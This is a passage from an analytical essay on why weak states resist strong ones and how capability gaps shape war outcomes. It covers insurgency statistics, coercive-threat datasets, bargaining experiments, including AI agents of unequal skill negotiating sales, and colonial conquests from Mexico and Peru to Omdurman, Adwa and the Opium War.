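Arreguín-Toft explains the outcomes of unequal wars by how the two sides' strategies interact. A side using a direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while one using an indirect strategy, such as guerrilla warfare, tries to wear down the enemy's will to fight. If both sides choose the same approach, the stronger side's resources should decide the war. If they choose opposite approaches, as when a conventional army chases guerrillas who avoid battle, the war drags on and the stronger side may lose patience. In his data, the stronger side won 76% of the wars with matching approaches, and the weaker side won 63% of those with opposite approaches.

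These figures support the view that strategy matters, but strategy alone cannot explain the decline. If the two win rates had stayed constant, the two sides would have had to use opposite approaches in about four-fifths of wars after 1950 for the weaker side to win 55% of them. That is far more than Arreguín-Toft counted. Strategy also depends partly on other conditions, because guerrillas need somewhere to hide, people to feed them and often a foreign supplier of weapons.

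*Rage Against the Machines* (2009), by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, in which a government or occupying power fought rebels. The government or occupier won about 81% of the insurgencies before the First World War but only about 40% of later ones.

Lyall and Wilson attribute much of the change to mechanisation. Nineteenth-century armies moved on foot and got much of their food from the surrounding area, so their soldiers had constant contact with local people. Armies that travel in vehicles and get their supplies from distant bases have much less contact, so they find it harder to tell insurgents from bystanders and may turn locals against them by punishing the wrong people. In the data, armies were more likely to lose if they were more mechanised, were occupiers, or faced opponents with outside support.

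"Rage Against the Machines" also compares two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, one heavily mechanised and the other lighter and more reliant on foot patrols. Comparing them holds the country, period and army constant, which the long historical comparison cannot do. But two divisions are a very small sample, and they served in different parts of Iraq, where the population and the insurgency also differed.

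If Lyall and Wilson are right, some equipment that widens the measured capability gap also makes it harder to control a hostile population. Tanks can defeat an opposing army without helping soldiers find out who planted a bomb.

In his reply, *"Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion"* (2013), Paul MacDonald looks for the explanation in the colonial setting of many of these wars. His challenge is important because mechanisation spread at about the same time as mass nationalism and modern rifles, and foreign governments later became more willing to arm rebels. In 1870 a colonial power often faced a single community with no foreign backer, and could recruit that community's neighbours to help. By 1960 a colonial power was likely to face a national movement with foreign support. Comparing win rates across the two periods therefore cannot separate the effects of mechanisation from those of these political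 changes.

The weaker side's victories are also a poor measure of how it fared. In Vietnam, the United States lost about 58,000 soldiers and failed to achieve its aims, so a table of outcomes records a victory for the weaker side. But estimates of Vietnamese deaths run from more than a million to about three million, and the war was a catastrophe for the people who lived there compared with the no-interaction baseline.

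### Who chooses to fight

Win rates describe only the wars that took place, and weak states do not choose their wars at random. Suppose a powerful state makes demands of 100 weaker ones, and 90 give in. The ten that refuse have mountains to hide in, an ally on the way or something they would rather die than give up. If the powerful state wins five of those wars, its win rate is only 50 percent, even though it got its way with 95 of the 100 states.

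A change in which wars occur could also explain part of the decline that Arreguín-Toft found. If powerful states stopped attacking places they could easily conquer, perhaps because conquest had become less acceptable or less profitable, their remaining wars would be harder on average. Their win rate would fall even if no weak state had become better at fighting. This cannot be the whole explanation, since European empires lost wars in places they had earlier conquered, but it means the 55% figure is not the chance of winning that a typical weak state would have had if it had resisted.

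Studies of peace have the same problem. When a weak state gives up a port before anyone openly threatens it, the data record another year without conflict between two unequal neighbours.

A crushing defeat can produce peace as well. *Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* (2026) finds that states that suffered absolute defeats were less likely to use force again than states whose defeats were more limited. When they did have later disputes, these tended to be with countries other than the victor. A study of pairs of states would count the years after such a defeat as peace between the two, even if the victor dominated the loser.

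### The wars missing from the data

The studies of interstate war also leave out many of the widest capability gaps, because they include only recognised states. For the years before 1920, the Correlates of War project counts a political community as a state only if it had at least 500,000 people and received diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. Many African kingdoms and Indigenous nations therefore do not count as possible participants in interstate wars, even if they had governments, armies and territory.

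The Correlates of War project lists most overseas colonial wars separately, as wars between a state and an opponent outside the state system. Its catalogue for 1816 to 2007, published by Meredith Sarkees and Frank Wayman in *Resort to War* (2010), contains 163 of these and 95 interstate wars. A researcher who uses only the interstate list therefore misses all 163. Arreguín-Toft, Lyall and Wilson include colonial wars, so the omission mainly affects the claim that unequal states fight less often.

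China shows how odd the boundary can be. It enters the data in 1860 as one of the strongest states in the world, with more than 17% of the world's capabilities on the standard index, largely because of its enormous population. That same year, British and French troops captured Beijing and forced the Qing government to accept their terms, including permanent foreign diplomats in the capital.

Adding the colonial wars would weaken the case that large gaps keep the peace, but nobody can say by how much. To calculate how often such unequal groups fought, a researcher would need a list of all the communities an empire could have attacked, including those it left alone, traded with or absorbed without war. No such list exists, and many of these communities left no written records of their own.

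A state that loses its independence through conquest drops out of the data, so the years of foreign rule that follow count as neither conflict nor peace between unequal states.

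## Why weak states refuse strong ones: threat records and bargaining experiments

Weak states often refuse threats from powerful ones, even when they have little hope of winning a war. If a large capability gap made domination easy, a threat would usually be enough, and powerful states would seldom need to fight.

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) is the most detailed record. It covers 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another make some material change, such as handing over territory, and threatened force if it refused. Sechser left out threats against rebels, threats between states already at war, and demands that a state accept the loss of something the challenger had already seized. He counted a threat as successful only if the target complied in full, which happened in 87 episodes, or 41%.

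Threats from stronger states worked less often than other threats:

| State making the threat | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Outspent the target on its military | 163 | 36% |
| Did not outspend the target | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |

This doesn't mean that a bigger army makes a threat less effective. A state with a small army has reason to make threats only when it has some local advantage or is asking for little. Turkey, for example, threatened Britain, France and Italy in 1922 and 1923 over nearby land, far from those countries' main forces. A powerful state can risk making threats that will probably fail, since it may still be able to take what it wants. The data also omit unspoken demands, which may be all a strong neighbour needs. Still, a threat from a much stronger state is far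 from certain to work.

The American record is similar. In *Coercion, Survival, and War*, Haun (2015) counts 30 crises between the United States and much weaker states from 1950 to 2011. American leaders tried coercion, which Haun defines to include limited force such as air strikes, in 23 of them. The weaker state resisted in about half the cases, and about half of those ended in war. Threats without force failed in 13 of 19 attempts. Yet the United States achieved its main aims in 20 of the 30 crises, so weak states that refused often lost anyway.

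In some of these cases, the state making the threat wanted it to fail. Before the January 1991 deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait, the White House feared that Saddam Hussein would comply, because his best troops would then survive to threaten his neighbours again. Haun also argues that President George W. Bush had already decided on war when he made his demands of Iraq in 2002, and counted on using their failure to justify the war. Counting failed threats therefore overstates how often powerful states sincerely tried to get their way without war.

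In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser argues that military power emboldens states to make larger and riskier demands, an effect the balance-of-power writers emphasised. His model also implies that threats succeed more often against targets that seem determined to resist, because the challenger asks them for less. A high success rate may therefore mean only that the demands were small.

### Refusing one demand to prevent the next

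A weak state may fight over something minor because giving in would make it look like an easy target. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) includes this concern in a bargaining model. If the stronger state knows how much the weak state values its reputation, it can ask for less or offer something in return, and the weak state will accept. But military strength makes the stronger state more likely to underestimate how much reputation matters to the weak state, so it offers too little compensation and the weak state refuses.

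His main example is the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939. Besides the islands Fearon mentions, Stalin wanted a naval base at Hanko and a new border on the Karelian isthmus. He also wanted to avoid a war that would distract his army and might bring in Britain or France. Soviet negotiators tried to find out how much Finland would concede, once by pointing at a map and asking about one island after another, but the Finns would not cooperate. Stalin moderated his demands several times, but he believed Finland would not dare to fight and never offered terms it would accept.

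The Soviet Union attacked on 30 November. The war lasted more than three months and killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland then gave up more territory than Stalin had originally demanded, but it remained independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet demands for military bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following year. Geography and the performance of the Finnish army may explain much of the difference, but the Finns had good reason for the distrust that Fearon describes.

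This single case cannot show how often reputation matters. In a later study, Sechser found that weak states resist more often when the challenger is nearby, has attacked them before or can easily send forces abroad. All of these make future demands more likely. But Sechser acknowledged that the pattern does not prove that fear of future demands caused the resistance.

### Threats that cost too little

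In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues instead that opponents learn little from American threats. As with the announcements in Fearon's model, a threat shows determination only if making it involves sacrifice or risk, and the United States has reduced the sacrifice of using force by relying on volunteers, contractors, drones, allies and borrowed money. Its opponents may expect some bombing, but doubt that it would keep fighting until it won.

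Chamberlain finds that American threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. Reviewing her book in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser points out that these figures come from only 19 cases, 11 of them during the Cold War. He also disputes three of the Cold War successes. For example, Chamberlain credits American naval deployments with ending Syria's invasion of Jordan in 1970, while Sechser credits mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance. If these three cases are counted as failures, the Cold War rate falls to 27%, about the same as the later one. Haun, like Chamberlain, counts Syria as a success for coercion, so specialists disagree about what a threat achieved.

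Sechser also asks why anyone would doubt America's willingness to use force if doing so really required little sacrifice. He argues that air strikes require little sacrifice but long ground wars do not, and that opponents know this. In 2011, President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya while trying to coerce Muammar Gaddafi. Sechser concludes that Gaddafi fully understood the limits of American determination.

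This seems more convincing than the idea that easily made threats are uninformative. It also means a huge gap in destructive power can coexist with a much smaller gap in the ability to control a country, which the stronger side often needs. *Contra Schelling* attributes the weakness of coercion by dominant states to more recent changes, including greater interdependence. That may explain part of it, but Sechser's recount suggests that American threats often failed during the Cold War too.

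### Demands that a government could not survive

Haun thinks weak states usually refuse because complying would endanger the state or its rulers. A great power can expect to gain a lot from a war, so it has little reason to settle for a small concession. It therefore tends to demand things the target cannot safely concede, such as territory or a change of government.

Suppose a dictator thinks he has a 10% chance of staying in power if he fights and a 5% chance if he makes a humiliating concession. He may choose to fight even though war would be a disaster for the country.

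In February 1991, after weeks of bombing, Saddam accepted a Soviet plan that gave his army 21 days to leave Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush rejected the plan and demanded withdrawal within 48 hours, which would have forced the army to abandon heavy weapons and prepared defences. Haun argues that Saddam refused because losing them would have exposed Iraq's southern border and invited a revolt. Iraqi Shia and Kurds did rebel after the war, which suggests that his fear was reasonable.

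Haun notes some exceptions. Germany coerced Czechoslovakia into giving up homeland territory, and the Soviet Union did the same to the Baltic states. He treats survival as a concern about the current crisis, whereas explanations based on commitment problems are about later crises. That distinction is hard to maintain, because the danger a concession poses to a government often comes from what its enemies do next.

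Allen and Fordham (2011), in *From Melos to Baghdad*, tested several explanations for why weak states refuse the demands of powerful ones. They found that doubts about whether the stronger state would carry out its threat helped explain resistance, as did the value weak states place on sovereignty. The sovereignty finding gives Haun some support, since demands that touch on sovereignty or core territory are the most likely to threaten a government's survival. But a government may also refuse such demands on principle, even if it could survive accepting them.

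### Why a strong state's promises are hard to believe

A threat works only if the target expects to be better off complying. That requires assurance, a believable promise that compliance won't bring punishment or further demands. As the strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out, "One more step and I shoot" gives someone a reason to stop only if they believe the speaker won't shoot anyway.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a stronger state's threats are more believable because it is more likely to win a war. But its promises of restraint are less believable, because it could profitably threaten war again after the target complies.

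A hypothetical example shows how greater strength can produce a refusal. A weak state has territory worth 100, and a stronger neighbour demands a part worth 10. The neighbour will certainly attack if the weak state refuses, and the war would leave the weak state with 75 on average. If the weak state complies, it keeps 90 if the neighbour stops there. If the neighbour attacks anyway, the weak state ends up with 65 on average, because it has already given away 10. If it thinks these two outcomes are equally likely, complying is worth 77.5 on average, so it complies.

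Now suppose the neighbour becomes stronger, so that a war would leave the weak state with only 65, or 55 if it had already made the concession. If the weak state still saw a 50% chance of a later attack, it would comply, because complying would be worth 72.5. But if the neighbour's new strength makes a later attack 80% likely, complying is worth only 62, so the weak state refuses even though war has become worse for it.

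Cebul and colleagues' explanation is simpler than Sechser's. The target only has to believe that future demands will probably come whatever it does, not that fighting will deter them.

To test the argument, Cebul and colleagues surveyed 1,028 American adults in March 2018. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands. Japan administers these islands, which China calls the Diaoyu. China threatened to challenge American forces in the region if the United States refused, and promised peaceful relations if it agreed.

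The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States was militarily superior in the region. They also varied whether China had kept to an earlier agreement dividing some islands with Vietnam or had pressed for more. The table shows the average effects, with the first two outcomes on five-point scales and willingness to resist on a four-point scale:

| | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's restraint | Willingness to resist |
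|---|---|---|---|
| China is militarily superior | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Greater power made China's threat more believable and its promise less believable, as the theory predicted. But the effect on the threat was about twice as large, and overall people were less willing to resist a stronger China. The experiment therefore supports the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show that powerful states fail because they are powerful. A reputation for restraint made people less willing to resist without making China's threat less believable.

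Cebul and colleagues note that the typical participant was unsure whether China would carry out its threat, so greater power could still make the threat much more believable. When a threat is already certain, more power cannot make it more believable but can still weaken trust in the promise. This matters for extreme gaps, though the overall effect could go either way because more power also makes war worse for the target.

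The participants were also members of the public imagining themselves as advisers to a superpower, and the islands were not American territory. We can learn little from their answers about governments that expect to lose their own country.

Libya shows that a promise of restraint can help persuade a weaker state to disarm, but that the promise may not last. Before dismantling his nuclear programme in 2003, Gaddafi repeatedly sought assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government, and other governments considering a similar deal could conclude that such assurances might not hold.

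### Ukraine as a current case

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 after threats failed to win the concessions it wanted. The following month, an article on the University of Virginia's Batten School website, *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, compared the invasion with Stalin's attack on Finland. At talks in Istanbul in June 2025, Russia demanded that Ukrainian forces leave four regions entirely, including areas Russia had not captured. Ukraine refused and continued to seek outside guarantees against another attack.

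In the opinion article *Reversal of Thucydides' Maxim* (July 2026), Ranjan puts Russia's military budget at nearly ten times Ukraine's. He argues that if power alone decided such conflicts, Russia should have been able to dictate terms within weeks, yet Ukraine was still independent after more than four years.

The refusal fits the assurance argument well, because Russia had promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and then seized Crimea in 2014. But Haun's explanation also predicts a refusal, because Russia was demanding Ukraine's own territory, so we can't tell from this case which explanation matters more. The case is also a poor test of what a tenfold gap does by itself, since Western weapons and money narrowed the gap on the battlefield. Ukraine avoided Russian domination, but it suffered enormous casualties and the destruction of many of its towns.

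### Bargaining between unequal players in the laboratory

Experiments can remove some of these complications. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, had pairs of students in Munich bargain over a prize of 549 points, worth about €11. If they failed to agree, they fought for it in a contest that worked like a lottery. Each player bought as many tickets as they liked, one ticket won the whole prize, and both players paid for their tickets.

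The players were unequal because they paid different prices. In the nearly equal pairs, a ticket cost one player 4 points and the other 5. In the very unequal pairs, the prices were 2 and 7, which in theory gave the stronger player a 78% chance of winning. Some pairs bargained freely, with both players naming the share they wanted at the same time and fighting if the two demands added up to more than the prize. Other pairs received a proposed division based on their relative strength, and fought if either player rejected it. A 2015 version of the paper reports how often they fought:

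| | Nearly equal players | Very unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| Free demands | 26.9% | 53.2% |
| Outside proposal | 33.6% | 35.9% |

Inequality doubled the rate of conflict when players made their own demands, but made no significant difference when they had a proposal to accept or reject. One reason is that nearly equal players had an obvious solution, which was to split the prize evenly. Almost half of these pairs did so, compared with fewer than 1% of the very unequal pairs.

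The lack of an obvious solution explained only part of the fighting. In another version, Herbst and colleagues showed very unequal players the proposed division as a suggestion but let them demand what they liked, and they still fought 51% of the time. Many players wanted more than the proposal would have given them. It would have given the weaker player 122 points, but 89% of weaker players' demands were higher.

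The weaker players also rejected the proposal much more often than the stronger players, 33% of the time compared with 9%. Rejecting it tended to leave them worse off, since weaker players who bargained freely and ended up fighting gained fewer than 3 points on average. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some cared about their relative position and preferred a small chance of coming out ahead to the certainty of getting less than their opponents. The players met new partners at random in each round, so they could not have been trying to build a reputation. But the weaker players' rejection rate fell to about 20% in later rounds, which suggests that some early refusals were mistakes.

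The proposal reduced fighting between very unequal players, but it did not clearly help the weaker ones. With free demands, weaker players averaged 178 points when the pair reached a deal and almost nothing when it fought, or about 85 points per round. With the proposal, they fought less but averaged only 122 points from a deal, or roughly 80 points per round if they earned as little from fighting as before. Nearly all the gain from avoiding conflict therefore seems to have gone to the stronger players.

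Other versions of the experiment support Powell's argument about mismatches between power and benefits. When the proposal offered very unequal players a division suited to nearly equal ones, the stronger players rejected it 45% of the time. When it offered nearly equal players a division suited to very unequal ones, the weaker players rejected it 62% of the time.

Results from other games suggest that the rules matter a lot. In a laboratory arms race by Abbink (2019), in which the better-armed player could cripple the other, a balance of power helped keep the peace. In an experiment by Sheremeta and co-authors, letting players settle by a random device reduced conflict even between quite unequal opponents.

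These games were played for small sums, and people might be more cautious or more desperate if they could lose their country. In the Munich experiment, the players also switched between the strong and weak roles at random, so nobody was permanently at a disadvantage.

### Negotiations between AI agents of unequal ability

Some recent experiments have used AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, to study gaps in bargaining skill where neither side has more power to hurt the other. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents negotiated simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. Only the seller knew the wholesale price, and the buyer had a budget.

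The researchers compared sales in which a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, represented both sides with sales in which a weaker model represented one side. Sellers represented by a weaker model received 9.5% less on average, and buyers represented by one paid about 2% more. These figures cover only 39 negotiations that every pairing of models completed, and they probably depend mostly on the property sales, because property costs so much more than the other goods. Some weaker models also failed to follow their instructions, and one exceeded its buyer's budget about 12% of the time.

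Far better models have since replaced the ones that Zhu and colleagues tested, but a later trial with real goods found a similar disadvantage. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace that the company ran for 69 employees in December 2025. Each participant's AI agent had $100 to spend and could buy and sell personal belongings without further instructions. The company ran four versions of the market at once but carried out the trades from only one. In two versions, it randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

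Participants with the stronger model completed about two more deals each than those with the weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. It sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

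People with weaker agents did not seem to notice their losses. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else did, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the trial is weak evidence about markets in which companies try to exploit their customers. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) calls the evidence of such losses early and mentions two proposed remedies: giving everyone a basic level of service, and certifying agents so they can choose to deal only with others of similar ability.

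The setting also gave the weaker side a protection that weak states rarely have. Anyone who did not make a deal kept their belongings and money, so they were no worse off than if they had never bargained. The stronger agent could not punish the other side for refusing in either trial.

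## Colonial conquest: when better weapons gave control

Before the nineteenth century, better weapons alone seldom gave a small force control over a large population. In the most famous conquests, the European invaders also benefited from epidemics and civil wars, and local allies supplied many of their soldiers. Steamships, medicine and rapid-fire guns later made conquest much easier, though not always against opponents who had obtained modern rifles.

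### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million subjects, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had perhaps 200,000 people. The Spaniards had steel swords and armour. The Mexica, the empire's ruling people, had never seen horses and fought with wooden weapons edged with obsidian, a volcanic glass that cuts well but breaks against metal.

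These advantages won battles, but they did not give Cortés the capital, Tenochtitlan. The emperor, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into the city, and they took him hostage. In 1520 they massacred nobles at a festival, the city rose against them, and Cortés lost hundreds of men while escaping. He took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state long at war with the Mexica. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 small warships for the lake around the city, and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies, and the city fell in August.

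Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. The emperor had died in an epidemic, probably smallpox that had spread ahead of the Spaniards, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, came to meet Pizarro with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards ambushed them, killed thousands without losing a man, and captured Atahualpa.

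Before fighting, Spanish commanders were supposed to read Indigenous peoples the *Requerimiento*, a royal text of 1513 that demanded they accept the authority of the Church and the Spanish Crown or face war and enslavement. Spaniards often read it in Spanish to people who did not understand the language. Atahualpa negotiated his own terms with Pizarro, promising to fill a room with gold and silver in return for his freedom. His subjects delivered about six tonnes of gold and twelve of silver, but Pizarro kept the treasure and had him executed. Once the ransom had arrived, Atahualpa had nothing left to withhold, so Pizarro had little reason to keep the bargain.

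The Incas adapted to Spanish tactics, but too late. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, besieged them in Cuzco and destroyed four columns of reinforcements. Pizarro's men in the city probably survived only because thousands of Andean soldiers fought alongside them, including followers of Manco's brothers. An independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

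### Germs, steel and local allies

Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) is the best-known explanation of these conquests. Diamond lists guns, steel weapons, horses, ships, disease, centralised government and writing as the immediate causes, and traces them all to geography. Eurasia had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, so it developed dense farming populations earlier. Those populations caught new diseases from their livestock, and the survivors gained some immunity. Diamond accepts that the Spaniards had allies, but argues that many joined only after the Spaniards, fighting alone, had shown they were likely to win.

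The historian Matthew Restall gives the allies a much larger role in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). In a passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), he attributes the outcome mostly to disease, native disunity and Spanish steel. He thinks the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. Guns mattered little because there were few of them, damp air spoiled the powder, and a soldier was lucky to fire once before using his gun as a club. A steel sword let a Spaniard fight for hours with only light wounds, but its main effect, in Restall's account, was to keep the Spaniards alive until their allies could save them. Publishers Weekly's review, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, summarizes his view that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples. A reviewer in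 Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* agreed about the sword but found Restall less convincing when he played down the other Spanish weapons.

The two accounts agree about disease and steel. They differ over whether a large enough gap wins the invader allies, as Diamond suggests, or whether the society must already be divided. Tlaxcala offers some support for both views. Its army fought Cortés for weeks before its leaders allied with him, so they had seen what his men could do. But they were also already at war with the Mexica, and might have been much less interested in a powerful stranger otherwise.

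Yucatán is a better test, because the Spaniards brought the same weapons and diseases there but found no single empire to overthrow. Their first attempts to conquer it failed. They eventually allied with some of the ruling Maya families, but these alliances were often unreliable, and the last independent Maya kingdom did not fall until 1697. This suggests that Restall is right about the importance of local politics, since a centralised empire with resentful subjects was easier to take over than a region of small, independent states.

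Spain's ally Tlaxcala kept its own local government and received privileges that other communities did not, but it still became subject to Spain. The population of central Mexico probably fell by more than 80% over the following century, mostly because of disease, and Spain's allies died along with its enemies. Even peaceful contact with Europeans would have caused some of these deaths, but forced labour and disrupted farming made the epidemics worse.

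### Deference in Asia and Africa

Europeans had no such advantage from disease in Asia, and in tropical Africa disease killed them faster than it killed local people. They also faced states that already had steel, horses and often guns. J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, argues that Europeans therefore achieved much less in Asia and Africa before the late eighteenth century than most histories imply.

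Sharman disputes the "military revolution" thesis, which holds that constant war in Europe produced gunpowder tactics and strong states that then conquered the world. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that European expeditions overseas lacked the revolution's defining features, such as massed musketeers and huge armies. These small forces succeeded by winning local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful local rulers. According to a New York Journal of Books review of his 2019 book, *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman thinks Europeans understood that they could not defeat the great Asian empires.

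In 1686 the English East India Company went to war with the much stronger Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and lost. Mughal forces seized its trading posts and besieged Bombay, and the company had to beg for pardon and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees. The emperor then let it resume trading because the trade brought him revenue. Elsewhere, Zheng Chenggong, a Chinese commander, drove the Dutch from Taiwan in 1662, and Omani forces took Mombasa from the Portuguese in 1698.

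The economic historian Philip Hoffman argues the opposite. By his count, Europeans already controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800, before industrialisation had spread beyond Britain. By 1914, they had conquered 84%, according to History News Network's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* He attributes much of this to gunpowder weapons, which let "a small number of people" exercise a lot of influence, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016). He asks why Europe led in a technology that China had invented.

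In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Hoffman answers the title question by modeling war as a tournament in which two rulers can compete for a prize. To compete, each must first pay a fixed cost to set up an army or navy, and then choose how much effort to put into fighting. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the combined effort.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10. If the two rulers can raise money and troops equally easily, each spends another 25, wins half the time and gains 15 on average, so both choose to fight. Now suppose one ruler has to pay three times as much for the same effort, perhaps because his nobles resist taxes. His chance of winning falls to a quarter and he would lose almost 4 on average, so he stays out and there is no war.

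In this model, a large gap keeps the peace but also stops military progress, because rulers improve their weapons by using them. Hoffman argues that western Europe's rulers were evenly enough matched to keep fighting and found it relatively easy to raise taxes. China had long periods without a rival of similar size. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, a review of Hoffman's book, adds that Chinese taxes were low and that defence against nomads left less money for a navy. A large gap within a region could therefore keep it peaceful but leave it militarily weaker than other regions.

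Hoffman is most convincing about the sea. Portuguese warships could defeat almost any other ship in the Indian Ocean, and Portugal used them to make merchants buy passes. Europeans had a much smaller lead on land. Andrade (2011), in *An Accelerating Divergence?*, argues that China had its own gunpowder revolution in the 1300s. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) conclude that only the artillery fortress, with walls designed for cannon warfare, proved useful to Europeans everywhere. It helped them keep what they had taken, but could not bring down an empire like the Mughals'. Hoffman's 35% also includes the Americas, where disease did much of the damage, so the figure doesn't show how much of Asia Europeans could have conquered with guns alone.

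Bengal is a harder case for Sharman, and StrategyPage complains that he does not properly explain Britain's success in India. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 East India Company troops, most of them Indian, against an army of about 50,000. Clive had secretly promised the throne to Mir Jafar, a senior enemy commander, who kept his large force out of the fighting. The company then gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and by the 1790s it had more revenue than any Indian state. A fairly small military advantage and a bribe had given the company a large advantage in wealth, which it used to pay for further conquests.

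### Steamships, quinine and rapid-fire guns

The gap became much wider in the nineteenth century, and Sharman accepts that industry and medicine then gave Europeans control over most of the world. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick argued that new technology reduced the cost of conquest so much that governments and adventurers took territory they would previously have left alone.

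Steamships came first and could carry guns upriver, but malaria still made the interior of tropical Africa deadly for Europeans. A British steamship expedition up the Niger in 1832 lost about 39 of its 48 Europeans. On another expedition in 1854, the members took regular doses of quinine to prevent malaria, and all the Europeans survived. Breech-loading rifles, which a soldier could reload while lying down, spread in the 1860s and 1870s. The Maxim gun of 1884 fired about ten bullets a second.

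In the bargaining model, these inventions mostly changed how much the stronger side lost by fighting. Europeans could defeat many African armies in a single battle long before 1850, but they could not keep soldiers alive in the interior long enough to govern it. Local rulers' leverage had depended partly on malaria, and quinine removed much of that leverage even though their armies were no weaker.

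Headrick explains persuasively why conquest became possible, but is less convincing on why Europeans wanted it. Rivalry between European governments helps explain why they divided up nearly all of Africa within about 30 years. The same technology also failed in some places. In his later book *Power over Peoples* (2010), Headrick stresses that an advantage in one environment may be of little use in another, as British forces discovered in the mountains of Afghanistan.

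### Omdurman and Adwa

Two battles in north-east Africa, fought only two and a half years apart, show how much depended on access to modern weapons. The figures are approximate, especially for the African armies:

| | Adwa, Ethiopia, 1896 | Omdurman, Sudan, 1898 |
|---|---|---|
| Invading force | 18,000 Italian and Eritrean troops | 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops |
| Defending force | 100,000 | 52,000 |
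| Invaders killed | 6,000–7,000 | 50 |
| Defenders killed | 4,000–5,000 | 11,000 |

The defenders at Omdurman belonged to an Islamic state that had ruled most of Sudan since its founder, the Mahdi, led a revolt against Egyptian rule. General Kitchener brought the invading army most of the way by river steamer and by a desert railway built for the campaign. The Mahdist army charged across open ground in daylight, into fire from artillery, Maxim guns, rifles and gunboats on the Nile. More than 200 defenders died for each invader killed. Britain aimed to destroy the Mahdist state, so concessions would not have saved it. Britain and Egypt then governed Sudan until 1956.

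Even here, terrain, tactics and local recruits mattered too. In 1883 the Mahdists had led an Egyptian army of about 10,000 deep into dry country and wiped it out, despite its modern rifles, artillery and machine guns. At Omdurman some of their commanders urged a night attack, which would have made Kitchener's guns much less effective. About two-thirds of Kitchener's soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese.

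The Ethiopians at Adwa had a much smaller disadvantage in weapons, and they far outnumbered the Italians. Their emperor, Menelik II, had spent years buying rifles and some artillery from European suppliers, including Italy, which had once hoped to use him against a rival. In 1889 he signed a treaty with Italy. The Italian version required Ethiopia to conduct its foreign relations through Italy, which made Ethiopia a protectorate, while the Amharic version only allowed Ethiopia to do so. Menelik rejected the Italian reading, and Italy invaded.

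Luck also played a part. Menelik's army was running out of food and might soon have had to disperse, but the Italian government was pressing its general for a victory. The general advanced at night in separate columns, which lost contact with each other in the mountains, and the Ethiopians defeated them one at a time. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year, though it kept Eritrea.

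Adwa supports the idea that a weaker state can protect itself by narrowing the gap, especially when its potential conquerors compete to sell it weapons. But Menelik paid for many of his rifles with ivory, gold and tribute from peoples to the south, whom he was using the rifles to conquer. The protection didn't last. In 1935 Italy invaded again, with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country until 1941.

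### China and Japan

China and Japan both faced demands backed by Western navies they could not match. China fought and lost, while Japan gave in and then rebuilt its government and armed forces.

The First Opium War began after the Chinese official Lin Zexu confiscated more than 20,000 chests of opium from mostly British merchants in 1839. Britain sent a fleet and about 4,000 soldiers to demand compensation and better terms of trade. Its most effective ship was the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer that could fight in shallow rivers and tow sailing warships into position.

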